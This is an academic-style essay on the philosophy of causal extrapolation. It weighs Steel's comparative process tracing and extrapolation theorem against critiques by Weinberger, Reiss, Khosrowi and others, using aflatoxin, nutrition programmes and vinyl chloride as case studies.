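Like unanimity, consonance is not necessary for a positive average. When it fails, the theorem does not apply, and inferring the direction requires knowing the sizes of the opposing effects. Consonance may also depend on sizes. A target in which every woman's pregnancy probability *p* is below 0.3 satisfies it, but only because 3 is then greater than 10*p*. Weinberger's objection to Steel starts from this dependence on sizes.

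### Comparative process tracing

To apply the theorem to people, a toxicologist needs to know whether some people have an undisrupted mechanism from the chemical to cancer. Steel proposes finding this out by comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the study animal, stage by stage. They then compare it with the mechanism in people at the stages where the two are most likely to differ in ways that matter. The more alike the two are at these stages, the stronger the grounds for extrapolating.

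This is also his answer to the extrapolator's circle. Researchers do not need to know the whole mechanism in the target. They can often compare single stages without exposing anyone to harm, using blood samples or human cells in a dish. They can skip stages at which species rarely differ, and they can use a late stage to check earlier ones. For example, if a difference in how the body absorbs or converts a chemical would have to affect the amount of DNA damage, researchers can compare the damage without comparing the earlier stages.

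Steel notes that the shortcut works only if no path bypasses the stages being checked. Two early differences might also offset each other. For example, a species might convert the chemical twice as fast but also clear it twice as fast, and end up with the same damage. A researcher who concluded that the early stages were alike would be wrong about the mechanism, but this error would not affect the extrapolation if the rest of the process depended only on the damage.

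Researchers also need to know where species tend to differ. For chemicals that cause cancer, Steel relies on what toxicologists have learned from comparing species. He accepts that their data might not be representative, but considers this an ordinary statistical problem, not one specific to extrapolation. Jeremy Howick and colleagues, whose argument Weinberger reports, think that this step makes the reasoning circular again. They argue that to find the stages at which two species might diverge, researchers need data from both, including data about the stages they then assume to be alike.

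IARC's evaluations suggest that this kind of reasoning can work without direct evidence about the target. Williamson reports that when the agency assessed benzo[a]pyrene, it found no human studies that had measured both exposure to it and the relevant cancers. It still judged carcinogenicity in humans established, because there were excellent animal studies and excellent evidence that the human mechanisms were similar. IARC did not extend to people the finding that d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, because a protein responsible for the kidney damage is specific to male rats. Evidence about mechanisms determined both conclusions, but neither case includes an independent test of whether the conclusion was correct.

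### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and humans

Steel's main example is aflatoxin. Populations that eat a lot of it have high rates of liver cancer, but many people in the same populations are infected with hepatitis B, which is also associated with liver cancer. The two obvious laboratory animals respond to it very differently. *Interspecies differences in cancer susceptibility and toxicity* (Oesch, Hengstler and colleagues, 1999) describes rats as the most sensitive species and mice as the most resistant, unaffected by dietary levels a thousand times higher than those that affect rats.

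Liver enzymes convert aflatoxin into an epoxide, a highly reactive compound. The liver can neutralise the epoxide by attaching a molecule called glutathione to it. Any epoxide that remains can bind to DNA, forming an adduct. If the cell fails to repair the adduct correctly, the adduct can cause a mutation and eventually a tumour. According to AOP-Wiki, an online database of pathways from chemical exposure to harm, essentially this sequence occurs in many species, including humans.

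The stage at which the liver neutralises the epoxide is the most informative. *Biochemical and molecular aspects of mammalian susceptibility to aflatoxin B1 carcinogenicity* (1995) lists the balance between making and neutralising the epoxide among the factors that make a species susceptible. Mice make the epoxide at least as fast as rats do, so a researcher who compared only the first stage would expect mice to get cancer too.

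Heinonen, Fisher and colleagues (1996), in *Determination of Aflatoxin B1 Biotransformation and Binding to Hepatic Macromolecules*, compared the later stages directly. They cut thin slices from the livers of three human donors, kept them alive in a culture medium and exposed them to aflatoxin for two hours. They then compared them with rat liver slices treated the same way. They had already done similar work with mice. The table combines their results with the evidence Steel cites.

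| Stage | Rats | Mice | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the epoxide | Yes | Yes, faster | Yes |
| Neutralising it with glutathione | Slow | About 70 times the rate in rats | None detected in three livers |
| Adducts in liver DNA | Many | Less than 2% of the level in rats | 3%, 13% and 26% of the level in male rats |
| Characteristic mutations | In living animals | – | In cultured cells |
| Liver cancer | Yes | Highly resistant | Associated with exposure |

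At the second stage humans clearly resemble rats more than mice. The smallest amounts that the researchers could have detected were between 62% and 98% of the amount that rat liver produced, so despite the result "none detected", the three human livers might have neutralised the epoxide nearly as fast as rat liver. They could not have neutralised it anywhere near as fast as mouse liver, and earlier laboratory work had also found little or no such activity in human liver.

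In rats, aflatoxin tends to cause mutations that replace guanine–cytosine pairs in DNA with adenine–thymine pairs, and researchers have found the same change in cultured human cells. These mutations also support Steel's conclusion that the rat is the better model. A toxicologist can therefore say that at least some people have an undisrupted path from aflatoxin to liver cancer.

None of this shows that the paths are consonant in humans, because tracing one path does not reveal whether another works against it. Williamson describes a case where this was a serious concern. In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol causes atherosclerosis in rabbits and that the mechanism responsible also occurs in people. But the same association did not appear in rats and several other non-herbivores, which suggested that another mechanism was masking the effect in them.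 Humans might have had that mechanism too, so his experiments did not establish that cholesterol causes atherosclerosis in people.

### Could the comparison also bound the size?

Comparing stages can sometimes give a lower bound on the size of an effect. If people form at least as many adducts as rats at the same dose, and each adduct is at least as likely to lead to cancer in a person as in a rat, then the effect in people is at least as large as in rats. Trott attributes this kind of reasoning to Steel's discussion of aflatoxin, and says that rats had substantially fewer adducts than human cells.

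Heinonen and colleagues found the reverse. The human livers had between 3% and 26% as many adducts as those of male rats. They had expected people to form more adducts than rats, because human livers barely neutralise the epoxide. They suggest that people either make less of the epoxide or have some unknown way to prevent or repair the damage. So a comparison at the stage where the species most obviously differ would have suggested that humans form more adducts than rats, but measurements one stage later showed that they form fewer.

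The result also depends on which rats researchers use. Heinonen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on isolated liver cells, in which cells from three human donors had adduct levels of 25, 53 and 69 picomoles per milligram of DNA, compared with 203 in male rats and 38 in female rats. All three human levels were below the male rats' level, but two were above the females'.

If people form fewer adducts than rats, the effect in people can still be bounded, but the bound is weaker. Suppose a dose raises the risk of liver cancer by 40 percentage points in male rats, people form 3% as many adducts, and risk is proportional to the number of adducts. If each adduct is at least as dangerous in a person as in a rat, the effect in people is at least 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 points. If people form 26% as many adducts, it is at least 10.4 points. If each adduct is at most as dangerous in a person as in a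 rat, the same figures are upper bounds.

It is hard to know which assumption to make, if either. The slices lasted a few hours, but cancer develops over years, during which cells repair some adducts and form new ones. Hepatitis B also changes the risk, and experiments on rats without the virus cannot measure that effect. A study in China cited by Heinonen and colleagues found that, compared with people who had neither, the risk of liver cancer was 3.4 times as high in people exposed to aflatoxin alone, 7.3 times as high in those with hepatitis B alone, and about 60 times as high in those with both. Aflatoxin exposure was therefore associated with roughly eight times the risk among people with the virus (60 ÷ 7.3), compared with 3.4 times among people without it.

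A substitute for liver DNA could provide better evidence about living people. Wild (1996), in *Aflatoxin Albumin Adducts*, set out to test whether the amount of aflatoxin bound to albumin, a blood protein, correlates with the amount bound to liver DNA across rodent species. If it also does in people, a blood sample can replace a liver sample.

The aflatoxin case fits Steel's claim about direction better than it fits the idea of a lower bound. How the size of the effect compares between rats and humans depends on the rat's sex and the human donor, but adducts formed in all the human samples.

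### Guala's account by analogy

The philosopher Francesco Guala had already defended another account of extrapolation, based on experimental economics. One of his examples is the US Federal Communications Commission's sale of broadcasting licences. Economists tested several auction designs in the laboratory in 1993–94, and the design the commission used in 1994 produced the results they expected. Guala treats an extrapolation like this as an argument by analogy. Researchers have reason to expect the same result in the target if it resembles the laboratory in the relevant respects, and the claim that it does is an empirical hypothesis about the particular case.

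According to Russo, Steel objects that Guala does not say enough about where and how to compare the mechanisms. This leaves the problem of the extrapolator's circle unsolved.

Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, replied that the two accounts are not different in spirit. He called Steel's the best analysis of extrapolation so far and more detailed than earlier accounts based on analogy, but argued that researchers may sometimes extrapolate without tracing a process. His example is the auctioning of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico, where economists did not need a full account of how bidders decide. In a passage that Williamson quotes, Guala says that large parts of a mechanism can stay in a black box if there is good reason to think the laboratory and the target share them.

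Steel conceded that comparative process tracing is a form of argument by analogy but did not think this damaged his project. He then proposed a general theory of such arguments, using diagrams in which either arrows or plain lines can join variables. In this theory, researchers guard against false analogies by looking for distinctive markers, which are traces that one mechanism would leave and its rivals would not. The mutations that aflatoxin causes could serve as such a marker.

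Little disagreement seems to remain about what justifies an extrapolation. Williamson agrees with Guala that researchers can have grounds for thinking two mechanisms similar without knowing their details. He counts comparative process tracing as one way of showing similarity, alongside evolutionary relatedness and checking whether a result holds across many populations. But consonance is harder to establish without knowing the details of the mechanism. If inexperience makes bidders offer too much and memories of past losses make them offer too little, an economist who knows only that students overbid in the laboratory cannot tell which influence will be stronger among oil companies.

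Steel is less confident about extrapolation in some of the social sciences than in biology, partly because a policy can change the mechanism it was meant to use. Trott recounts an example that Steel takes from the anthropologist James Scott, in which a government irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. At first almost everyone gained, including poor villagers who lived on wages from field work. But the second crop required a quick harvest, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers, whose wages suffered. Someone who traced the mechanism in the first year would have found that more rice meant more paid work. If they had recommended irrigation to other villages for that reason, they would have been relying on a mechanism that irrigation itself later disrupted.

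## The objection that direction is no easier to transfer than size

Researchers can use Steel's theorem to learn about the target only if they already know that some people there have a working mechanism and that no combination of mechanisms lowers the outcome. In a chapter of his dissertation, Weinberger asks where that knowledge could come from. He concludes that comparative process tracing does not differ in substance from simple induction, that claiming only direction does not explain how to extrapolate between populations that differ, and that the theorem does not justify any extrapolation.

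### Simple induction, stage by stage

Weinberger thinks Steel rejects simple induction too hastily, since whether it works depends on which effect researchers extrapolate. He supposes that coriander leaves make 15% of Americans nauseous and nobody in Japan, and that a single gene accounts for the difference. Anyone who extrapolates the American average will wrongly expect some nausea in Japan. But researchers who measure the effect separately in Americans with and without the gene can assume both results hold in Japan. They will correctly predict no nausea, because nobody there has the gene.

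Weinberger argues that process tracing relies on the same kind of assumption. Researchers skip the stages at which they don't expect species to differ, and thereby assume that people are like rats at those stages. They examine people directly at the remaining stages, so they extrapolate only at the skipped ones, and they do that by simple induction.

The grounds for skipping a stage have to come from past comparisons between species. Steel says that whether those comparisons are representative is an ordinary sampling problem. Weinberger disagrees, because in an ordinary sampling problem the observed and unobserved cases come from the same distribution, and whether rats and people do is what is in doubt. He suggests that either Steel has not escaped the extrapolator's circle, or anyone can escape it by assuming that the unexamined parts of a mechanism are alike, in which case the circle was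 never much of a problem.

In Steel's defence, assuming similarity at a few stages of a process is less risky than assuming it for the whole process, and comparing stages can give a different answer from simple induction. With aflatoxin, simple induction gave toxicologists no reason to prefer the results from rats or those from mice, but comparing stages gave them a reason to rely on the rats. Weinberger grants much of this. He counts it in Steel's favour that biologists have a lot of data on how species differ, and calls the strategy of combining assumed similarities with partial observations of the target "extremely fecund".

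He is therefore right about what process tracing depends on, but his criticism is no reason to prefer another method, because every method of extrapolation has to assume that something stays the same. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula, for example, assumes that people of the same age respond alike in Los Angeles and New York.

### How far the effect might have fallen

Steel turned to claims about direction partly to answer LaFollette and Shanks, who held that any causally relevant difference blocks extrapolation. Rats and people obviously differ in ways that affect their response to drugs, so this principle would rule out almost every inference from animals. It also leads to the extrapolator's circle, because only a study of the whole process in people could establish that no relevant difference exists. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, credits the circle to LaFollette and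 Shanks as well as to Steel.

The principle rules out too much. People also differ from one another in causally relevant ways, so under the principle doctors could not apply a trial's results to patients who were not in it. Weinberger agrees with Steel that the principle is too strong, because an effect can be larger in one population than in another and still be positive in both. But he thinks this shows only that the direction can be the same, not how anyone could know that it is.

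Weinberger gives the example of a cause that raises the expected value of an outcome by 0.3 in the study setting. The effect in the target is still positive only if it has fallen by less than 0.3. To conclude that it is positive, researchers need some idea of how far it might have fallen, which means knowing something about its size. They need this knowledge even if they report only the direction. Weinberger concludes that the distinction between qualitative and quantitative claims "can play no epistemic role" in Steel's account.

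The obvious reply is Steel's point that direction requires less knowledge than size, since researchers only have to rule out effects of zero and below. How much this helps depends on how large the effect is compared with its variation between populations. Suppose that effects in populations like the target follow a bell curve centred on the study's result, with a standard deviation of 0.1:

| Effect in the study setting | Chance that the target's effect is positive | Chance that it is within 0.05 of the study's |
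|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.9% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 38% |

In the top row, researchers can be almost certain of the direction while knowing little about the size. Weinberger could accept these numbers and still object that the standard deviation of 0.1 is knowledge about sizes, which researchers would have to get from populations that resemble the target. So this reply shows that researchers need less knowledge about sizes to infer the direction than to estimate the size, but it doesn't show that they can infer the direction without any.

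Sometimes researchers can learn the direction of an effect without estimating its size. Suppose a toxicologist knows that a chemical affects cancer in people only by damaging DNA, and that this damage never protects anyone. She can conclude that the chemical doesn't reduce cancer in people, however small its effect, and that it increases cancer if the damage causes even a few cases. Weinberger says that nobody can extrapolate direction without "tracking the magnitudes of the effects", which seems too strong when no causal path works against another. He is right about cases like the contraceptive pill, where paths work in opposite directions and nobody can tell the direction of the overall effect without comparing their strengths. He is also right that the toxicologist needs a reason to believe her assumptions about people, and that claiming only a direction doesn't give her one.

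### What the theorem leaves open

Weinberger says the extrapolation theorem "does not appear to have anything to do with extrapolation", because its premises and its conclusion concern the same population. The overall effect of a cause is its effect through all the mechanisms together, so the assumption that every combination of mechanisms raises the outcome already contains most of the conclusion.

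Steel answers briefly that process tracing establishes that the target has a mechanism, and that the theorem then implies a positive effect. Weinberger objects that researchers cannot trace one path as though the others did not exist. Suppose that exercise lowers the risk of heart disease both by reducing body fat and by improving sleep. A causal diagram that showed only the body-fat path would wrongly imply that exercise makes no difference to the risk among people with equal body fat. Researchers can correct the diagram by adding a direct arrow from exercise to heart disease to represent all the other paths. But the paths may also interact. If losing fat lowered the risk more for people who sleep well, adding up the separate effects of fat and sleep would give the wrong total.

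A deduction about the target can be useful even if it isn't an inference from one population to another. Researchers can use the theorem to identify what they need to find out about the target. Process tracing can often establish part of this by showing that some people there have an undisrupted mechanism. But Steel offers no comparable method for establishing consonance, and Weinberger's criticism succeeds on that point.

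Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, discuss philosophers who consider evidence of mechanisms indispensable for extrapolation. Even they accept that such evidence can hardly rule out a counteracting mechanism in the target, and they rely on statistics to do so. Pérez-González and Iranzo themselves trust evidence of mechanisms more when it warns against an extrapolation than when it supports one.

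### Causes that nobody has introduced yet

Researchers can have statistics on what a cause does in the target only if the cause is already operating there. Khosrowi therefore distinguishes two kinds of extrapolation. In attributive extrapolation, the cause and its suspected effect are both present in the target, and researchers want to know whether the cause is responsible for the effect. In predictive extrapolation, the cause is not yet present, and researchers want to know what would happen if it were introduced.

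Aflatoxin was a case of attributive extrapolation, since people were already eating it and getting liver cancer. Studies had found an association between the two that remained after researchers took hepatitis B into account. So in Steel's main example, evidence from the target already suggested a direction, and process tracing helped to show that the association was causal.

Economists and policy researchers mostly have to predict. Khosrowi imagines a trial in which free insecticide-treated bed nets reduce malaria infections. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people may use them for fishing instead. To check for the same mechanism in a new region, researchers could use survey data to see whether households given nets hang more of them, and whether people in households with properly hung nets catch malaria less often. But if nobody has handed out nets there,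 no household has received or hung any, so there is nothing to compare. Researchers could create the data by distributing nets, but that would bring back the extrapolator's circle.

Reweighting the study's results does not avoid the difficulty. In another of Khosrowi's examples, extra lessons make ordinary schooling more effective in the study setting by helping students review the material. In the target, other students stigmatise those who need extra lessons, which lowers their confidence and test scores. An economist who adjusted for the larger number of students taking extra lessons in the target would predict a larger benefit from schooling, when the true benefit is smaller. To avoid this, the economist would have to know how the lessons work in the target.

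Khosrowi's conclusion applies only to process tracing that relies on quantitative observational data from the target, the evidence economists prefer. He suggests other sources. Researchers could catch mosquitoes in the new region and test whether the insecticide kills them. They could also ask residents what they would do with a free net, or consult people who know the local customs. Residents may overestimate how diligently they would use the nets, or give whatever answer they think will get them one, so researchers should compare several sources and perhaps ask people about their neighbours.

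The mosquito test resembles Steel's use of human cells in a dish. It suggests that the distinction between attribution and prediction matters less than whether researchers can test stages of the mechanism separately. A toxicologist can often do this for a chemical nobody has been exposed to, but it is harder when a stage consists of people's decisions. Khosrowi doesn't expect interviews to show exactly how much an effect will grow or shrink, but thinks they may show whether the mechanism's main features are the same. If so, predictive extrapolation lends Steel's view some support even though it also poses a problem for it, because the evidence still available is better suited to conclusions about direction than about size.

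### Support factors and two nutrition programmes

In *Evidence-Based Policy*, Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie propose an even weaker conclusion than Steel's. As Weinberger explains their argument, it concludes only that a policy will help at least some people in the target, though the policy could still do harm on average. The premises are that the policy worked somewhere, that it can play the same causal role in the target, and that its support factors (the other things it needs to have its effect) are present there.

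One of their examples is a nutrition programme that began in 1980 in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Community health workers taught women to make better use of the resources they had, and health centres weighed children to detect malnutrition and provided food as treatment. According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), malnutrition in the project areas fell at unprecedented rates, and an earlier study by the Bank attributed most of the fall to the programme. The Bank modelled a project in Bangladesh on the programme. The Bangladesh project ran from 1995 to 2002 and combined nutritional counselling with extra food for pregnant women and for malnourished children under two.

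Cartwright and Hardie suggest that the programme failed in Bangladesh because mothers-in-law, rather than mothers, distribute the family's food there. On their analysis, educating mothers did not play the causal role in Bangladesh that it played in Tamil Nadu, though educating whoever controls the food would have played the same role in both places. If mothers had controlled the food but families had too little of it, the programme would instead have lacked a support factor.

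Weinberger points out that this distinction depends on how researchers describe the cause. They could write a single equation for both places, in which a child's health depends on both the mother's and the mother-in-law's education. The mother's control of the food would then be a support factor present in Tamil Nadu and missing in Bangladesh.

The World Bank's evaluation suggests that the effect was smaller in Bangladesh than in Tamil Nadu but did not disappear. The project's monitoring showed large falls in severe malnutrition, but later studies found much less impact. Women gained as much weight in pregnancy as the project had aimed for, but so did women in the control areas, so only a small gain could be attributed to the project. Extra food did improve children's nutrition, especially among the most malnourished, and discouraging women from eating less during pregnancy led to some improvement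 in birth weight. The direction of at least some effects therefore seems to have carried over from Tamil Nadu, even though their size did not.

The evaluators also offer explanations that don't involve mothers-in-law. The World Bank found that women often learned the advice but didn't follow it. White and Masset (2007), in *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, attribute this to a lack of resources, including time. They add that poor targeting kept both the counselling and the feeding from reaching the intended groups. On this account, time and money were support factors. The quality of the programme may have been another, since Heaver (2002), in *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program*, credits the Indian success to good strategy, strong commitment and careful design at field level.

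Later evidence suggests that other household members matter too. *Engagement of husbands in a maternal nutrition program* (Nguyen, Frongillo and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a programme in Bangladesh that targeted husbands as well as wives, and found that involving husbands contributed substantially to pregnant women taking more supplements and eating a more varied diet. All these explanations are compatible, and someone planning the original project would have had to think of them in advance.

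Weinberger considers the search for support factors more useful for ruling policies out than for justifying them. If families have no food to spare, a planner can predict that advice on feeding children will achieve little, but if they do have food, the advice may still fail for a reason the planner hasn't thought of. Describing the cause more abstractly doesn't solve this problem. "Educate the person who controls the food" and "educate the person who supervises the child" could both describe what worked in Tamil Nadu, but following them might mean teaching different people in Bangladesh. Results from Tamil Nadu alone don't show which description to use.

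### Measuring effects path by path

Weinberger himself proposes measuring how much of an effect goes through each path. He calls this the mediation approach because it relies on mediators, variables that lie between a cause and its effect. For example, employment might stop former prisoners from reoffending by giving them money and by leaving them less free time. Researchers can estimate from local wages how much money a job would provide in another city, without running an employment programme there. If wages are much lower in that city, they can expect a smaller effect through money.

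Another of his examples is a student who meets a professor before handing in a paper. The meeting may improve the paper, and it may also change how the professor marks it. Let *x* be 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't, *m* the quality of the paper and *y* the mark. Leaving out random variation, his equations are

$$m = b + \beta x, \qquad y = c + \alpha x + \gamma m + \delta x m$$

where *b* is the quality that the paper would have had without a meeting and β is how much the meeting improves it. The effect of the meeting on the mark has three parts:

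- The direct effect, α + δ*b*, is what the meeting would do to the mark if the paper stayed as good as it would have been without it.
- The indirect effect, βγ, is what the improvement in the paper would do to the mark if no meeting had taken place.
- The remainder, βδ, arises because the value of a better paper depends on whether they met.

The direct effect covers every path that doesn't go through the quality of the paper, so researchers don't have to list those paths. This is Weinberger's partial answer to the problem of unknown unknowns and to the difficulty he raised about tracing one path among several.

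To see what this adds, suppose that the professor marks students she has met more strictly, especially if their papers are weak. Let α be −10, γ be 0.5 and δ be 0.1:

| | Study setting | Target where students take less advice | Target where students write worse papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality without a meeting (*b*) | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Improvement from the meeting (β) | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Direct effect | −4 | −4 | −7 |
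| Indirect effect | +5 | +2 | +5 |
| Remainder | +1 | +0.4 | +1 |
| Total effect on the mark | +2 | −1.6 | −1 |

The total effect changes direction in both targets, and nobody could predict this from the study's total of +2. But the direct effect stays the same if students differ only in how much advice they take, and the indirect effect stays the same if they differ only in how well they write without a meeting. The indirect effect is stable only if each extra point of quality is worth the same number of marks. Weinberger warns that this may be false, because a small improvement may raise a very poor paper's mark more than a good paper's.

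An ordinary randomised trial cannot separate these effects. Assigning meetings at random shows only the total effect. Assigning students papers of random quality would show how quality affects the mark, but it would break the link between the meeting and the paper, so it would not show how much of the meeting's effect goes through the paper. Social scientists have begun to develop more complicated experiments for this purpose.

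To use the results elsewhere, researchers also need to know that the professor in the target responds to meetings and to papers in the same way, so that α, γ and δ are unchanged. They need to know the target's *b* and β too. They can find *b* by reading papers written without meetings, but they cannot observe β if no meetings have taken place, which is the problem Khosrowi raises. Weinberger accepts that two populations can match at one link and differ at the next. He thinks that finding a match should make researchers more confident that the total effect is similar, though they can't tell from the match how confident to be.

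The approach can make the question of direction more precise even if β is unknown. When *b* is 60, the total effect is −4 + 0.6β, so the meeting raises the mark only if it improves the paper by more than about 6.7 points. A teacher who knows the students may be able to judge whether it will, even without being able to predict the mark. But finding that threshold required estimates of the size of each path, and whether the paper will improve by that much is itself a question about size.

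## Reiss's argument for starting from the target

Steel, Weinberger and Khosrowi all start with a result from a study setting and ask how much of it carries over to the target. Reiss thinks this is the wrong place to start. In *Against external validity*, he argues that researchers who want to know whether a chemical causes cancer in people should begin with that hypothesis and ask what evidence would establish it. Some of the evidence may come from rats, but researchers don't have to prove that the chemical causes cancer in rats before concluding anything about people.

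Reiss accepts that some extrapolations are safe. Nobody needs a new trial to know that parachutes will work for people unlike those who have used them so far, because the effect is so large that it outweighs any differences in bone fragility. Toxicologists rarely have such a margin. He objects that comparative process tracing requires too much knowledge, since biologists often understand a mechanism only long after they have accepted the causal claim it explains. His main objection is to the way of thinking that makes extrapolation seem necessary.

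### The charge of foundationalism

Reiss thinks the only sensible reason to study rats in order to learn about people is that researchers can experiment on rats and so learn about them more reliably. This reason rests on what he calls experimentalism, the view that randomised experiments are the gold standard for finding out about causes. Conservative experimentalists trust no other method, while liberal ones rank other methods by how closely they resemble a randomised experiment.

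Reiss considers experimentalism a form of foundationalism, the view that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs and that all other justified beliefs rest on them. For experimentalists, the basic beliefs are the results of randomised experiments, and they extrapolate from these to form beliefs about everything else.

Reiss objects that no method is reliable in itself. An ideal randomised trial changes the supposed cause and nothing else that could affect the outcome. In a real trial, the groups may differ by chance in a factor that affects recovery. Patients may work out which treatment they are getting because it works so well, or they may share the treatment with patients in the other group. Sicker patients may also drop out of one group more often than the other. Researchers who trust the result have to argue that none of this distorted it, and their argument depends on what else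 they know about the trial. Reiss adds that extrapolation is so poorly understood that even secure results would seldom justify conclusions about other populations.

This is a good argument against treating trials as beyond question, but people who talk about external validity don't have to do that. Reiss says he isn't accusing any philosopher of science of foundationalism, only of helping to rationalise the reasoning of scientists who are foundationalists. As historical evidence of the connection, he points out that Donald Campbell, who introduced the term "external validity", was an experimentalist.

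*Experimental practices and objectivity in the social sciences* (Jiménez-Buedo and Russo, 2021) gives a different account of the same history. Campbell's distinction began as part of a practical guide to common faults in the design of experiments. In a 2002 book, Campbell and his co-authors stated that validity is a property of inferences and not of designs, and that a randomised experiment does not guarantee a valid inference. This is close to Reiss's position. Jiménez-Buedo and Russo also think that the contrast between internal and external validity is misleading, but for a different reason. It encourages people to assume that each experiment supports one inference, when scientists with different background assumptions can legitimately draw different conclusions from it.

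### The arithmetic of the detour

Reiss also has a numerical argument. Suppose, as an experimentalist might, that every method gives the hypothesis it tests a fixed probability of being true. Let *p* be the probability that the best direct study gives to the claim about the target, *q* the probability that an experiment gives to the claim about the study setting, and *r* the reliability of the step from one to the other. Researchers should then extrapolate only if

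$$rq > p.$$

If *r* is 0.85, which Reiss calls very charitable, and direct study gives 0.7, then *q* must be greater than 0.7 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.82, for extrapolation to do better. Extrapolating from the study setting adds a second source of uncertainty, so both steps have to be fairly reliable.

If *r* is the probability that the claim holds in the target given that it holds in the study setting, then *rq* is the probability that it holds in both. This leaves out the cases where the claim is false in the study setting but true in the target. Aflatoxin and liver cancer might have been such a case for a toxicologist who had tested only mice. If *s* is the probability that the claim is true in the target when it is false in the study setting, the full probability is

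$$rq + s(1 - q).$$

With Reiss's values for *r* and *p*, the study result needs to be less certain than he thinks:

| Chance that the target claim is true if the study claim is false (*s*) | Probability the study claim needs (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 |

His figure is correct only if the claim cannot be true in the target without also being true in the study setting. But a larger *s* does not make the study better evidence. When *s* is 0.4, the target claim has a 40% chance of being true even if the experiment refutes the claim about the study setting. If *s* were equal to *r*, the experiment would be irrelevant to the target. How much researchers can learn from the experiment depends on the difference between *r* and *s*, which a comparison of *rq* with *p* leaves out.

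The argument also assumes that researchers have to choose between studying the target directly and extrapolating. Suppose they initially give the hypothesis a 50% chance. Direct evidence alone would raise this to 70%, and animal evidence alone to 60%. By Reiss's rule, they should ignore the animal evidence. But if the errors in the two kinds of evidence are independent, the combined odds in favour of the hypothesis are (7 ÷ 3) × (6 ÷ 4) = 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 78%, so the animal evidence is worth having even though it is weaker. Reiss would presumably accept this, because in his own theory researchers judge a hypothesis by the whole body of evidence. For a chemical that nobody has yet been exposed to, there may also be no direct study of exposed people to compare with the animal evidence.

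The value of *r* depends on what researchers extrapolate. In the earlier example where the study found an effect of 0.3, the direction had a 99.9% chance of carrying over, but the size had only a 38% chance of carrying over to within 0.05. If *r* is 0.999, *q* only has to exceed 0.70, whereas if *r* is 0.38, *rq* cannot reach 0.7 however good the experiment is. This supports Steel's advice to extrapolate only direction, as long as researchers can justify such a high value of *r*, but Weinberger doubts that they can.

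### Support and warrant

Reiss calls his alternative a pragmatist theory of evidence. He had set it out in a 2015 paper, with the 1950s controversy over smoking and lung cancer as his case study. On this theory, whether a hypothesis is justified depends on the context, which includes what researchers already know about similar cases, what they want the answer for, and norms such as requiring more evidence when more is at stake.

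The theory separates support from warrant. Support is any information that is relevant to assessing a hypothesis, such as a fingerprint on a murder weapon. Warrant is the degree to which the whole body of evidence justifies the hypothesis. Support can be direct or indirect:

- Direct support is a pattern that researchers are entitled to expect if the hypothesis is true. If smoking causes lung cancer, they can expect smokers to get it more often. They can also look for steps in the process, such as damage to DNA.
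- Indirect support is a pattern that is incompatible with some other explanation of the direct support. An apparent link between a cause and a disease might come from a common cause, for example, or from the way researchers selected their subjects.

One rival explanation for deaths attributed to lung cancer was misdiagnosis. A 1955 study showed that this could be the explanation only if the error were about ten times greater among men than among women, and among older people than among younger ones. Errors that large and systematic were extremely unlikely, so researchers could reject the explanation.

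Reiss distinguishes four grades of warrant (proof, strong, moderate and weak) by how many rival explanations researchers have ruled out and how significant those rivals are. Direct support alone provides no warrant, because even weak warrant requires ruling out some rivals.

Randomising is one way to rule out a rival, but there are others. Perhaps people who are prone to lung cancer are also more likely to take up smoking. Reiss replies that such proneness is most likely genetic, that genes account for only about 20% of cancer risk, and that heavy smokers have a vastly higher risk than non-smokers. (His figure of a 6,000-fold increase must be a slip, but the argument needs only a large one.)

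An example shows why the size matters. Suppose smoking is harmless, a gene triples the risk of lung cancer, and 50% of smokers have the gene but only 20% of non-smokers do. Smokers will then have 2 ÷ 1.4 = 1.43 times the risk of non-smokers. The gene could therefore explain an observed increase of 43%, but not a tenfold increase, because even if every smoker had the gene and no non-smoker did, smokers would have only three times the risk. IARC (2019) gives the same reason for treating a strong association as better evidence of causation than a weak one.

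### Vinyl chloride and the uses of animal evidence

Evidence from animals has several uses in this theory, the most modest of which is to suggest a hypothesis. Researchers usually suspect a carcinogen after doctors notice an unexpected number of cancers among people exposed to it, such as workers in a particular factory. But for a few substances, including mustard gas and the industrial chemical vinyl chloride, the evidence from animals came first. Reiss holds that an animal result that only suggests a hypothesis about people does not yet support that hypothesis.

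Animal experiments can also make a hypothesis more specific. "Vinyl chloride causes liver cancer in people" is hard to test, because alcohol, hepatitis, aflatoxin, obesity and several other things also cause liver cancer. But rats and mice exposed to vinyl chloride developed a particular liver tumour, angiosarcoma, and researchers later found the same tumour in exposed people. Because angiosarcoma is extremely rare, Reiss argues, other explanations could hardly account for this association.

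To see how much the rarity helps, suppose we would normally expect 5 cases of liver cancer and 0.01 cases of angiosarcoma in a group of workers, and that vinyl chloride causes 3 more cases, all angiosarcomas.

| What researchers count | Expected | Observed | Probability of at least this many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All liver cancers | 5 | 8 | 13% |
| Angiosarcomas only | 0.01 | 3 | About 1 in 6 million |

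Chance or heavy drinking among the workers could explain why researchers find eight cases instead of five when they count all liver cancers. But if they count only angiosarcomas, any rival explanation has to account for 300 times the expected number.

The evidence that justified the conclusion came from people. Researchers used the rat results only to decide what to look for, so it would not have mattered much if those results had been a poor guide. Researchers would have looked for angiosarcomas, found none and gone on to count other tumours. IARC warns that a chemical that causes cancer in animals need not cause it at the same site in people, so a study that recorded only the tumour seen in rats could miss a real effect.

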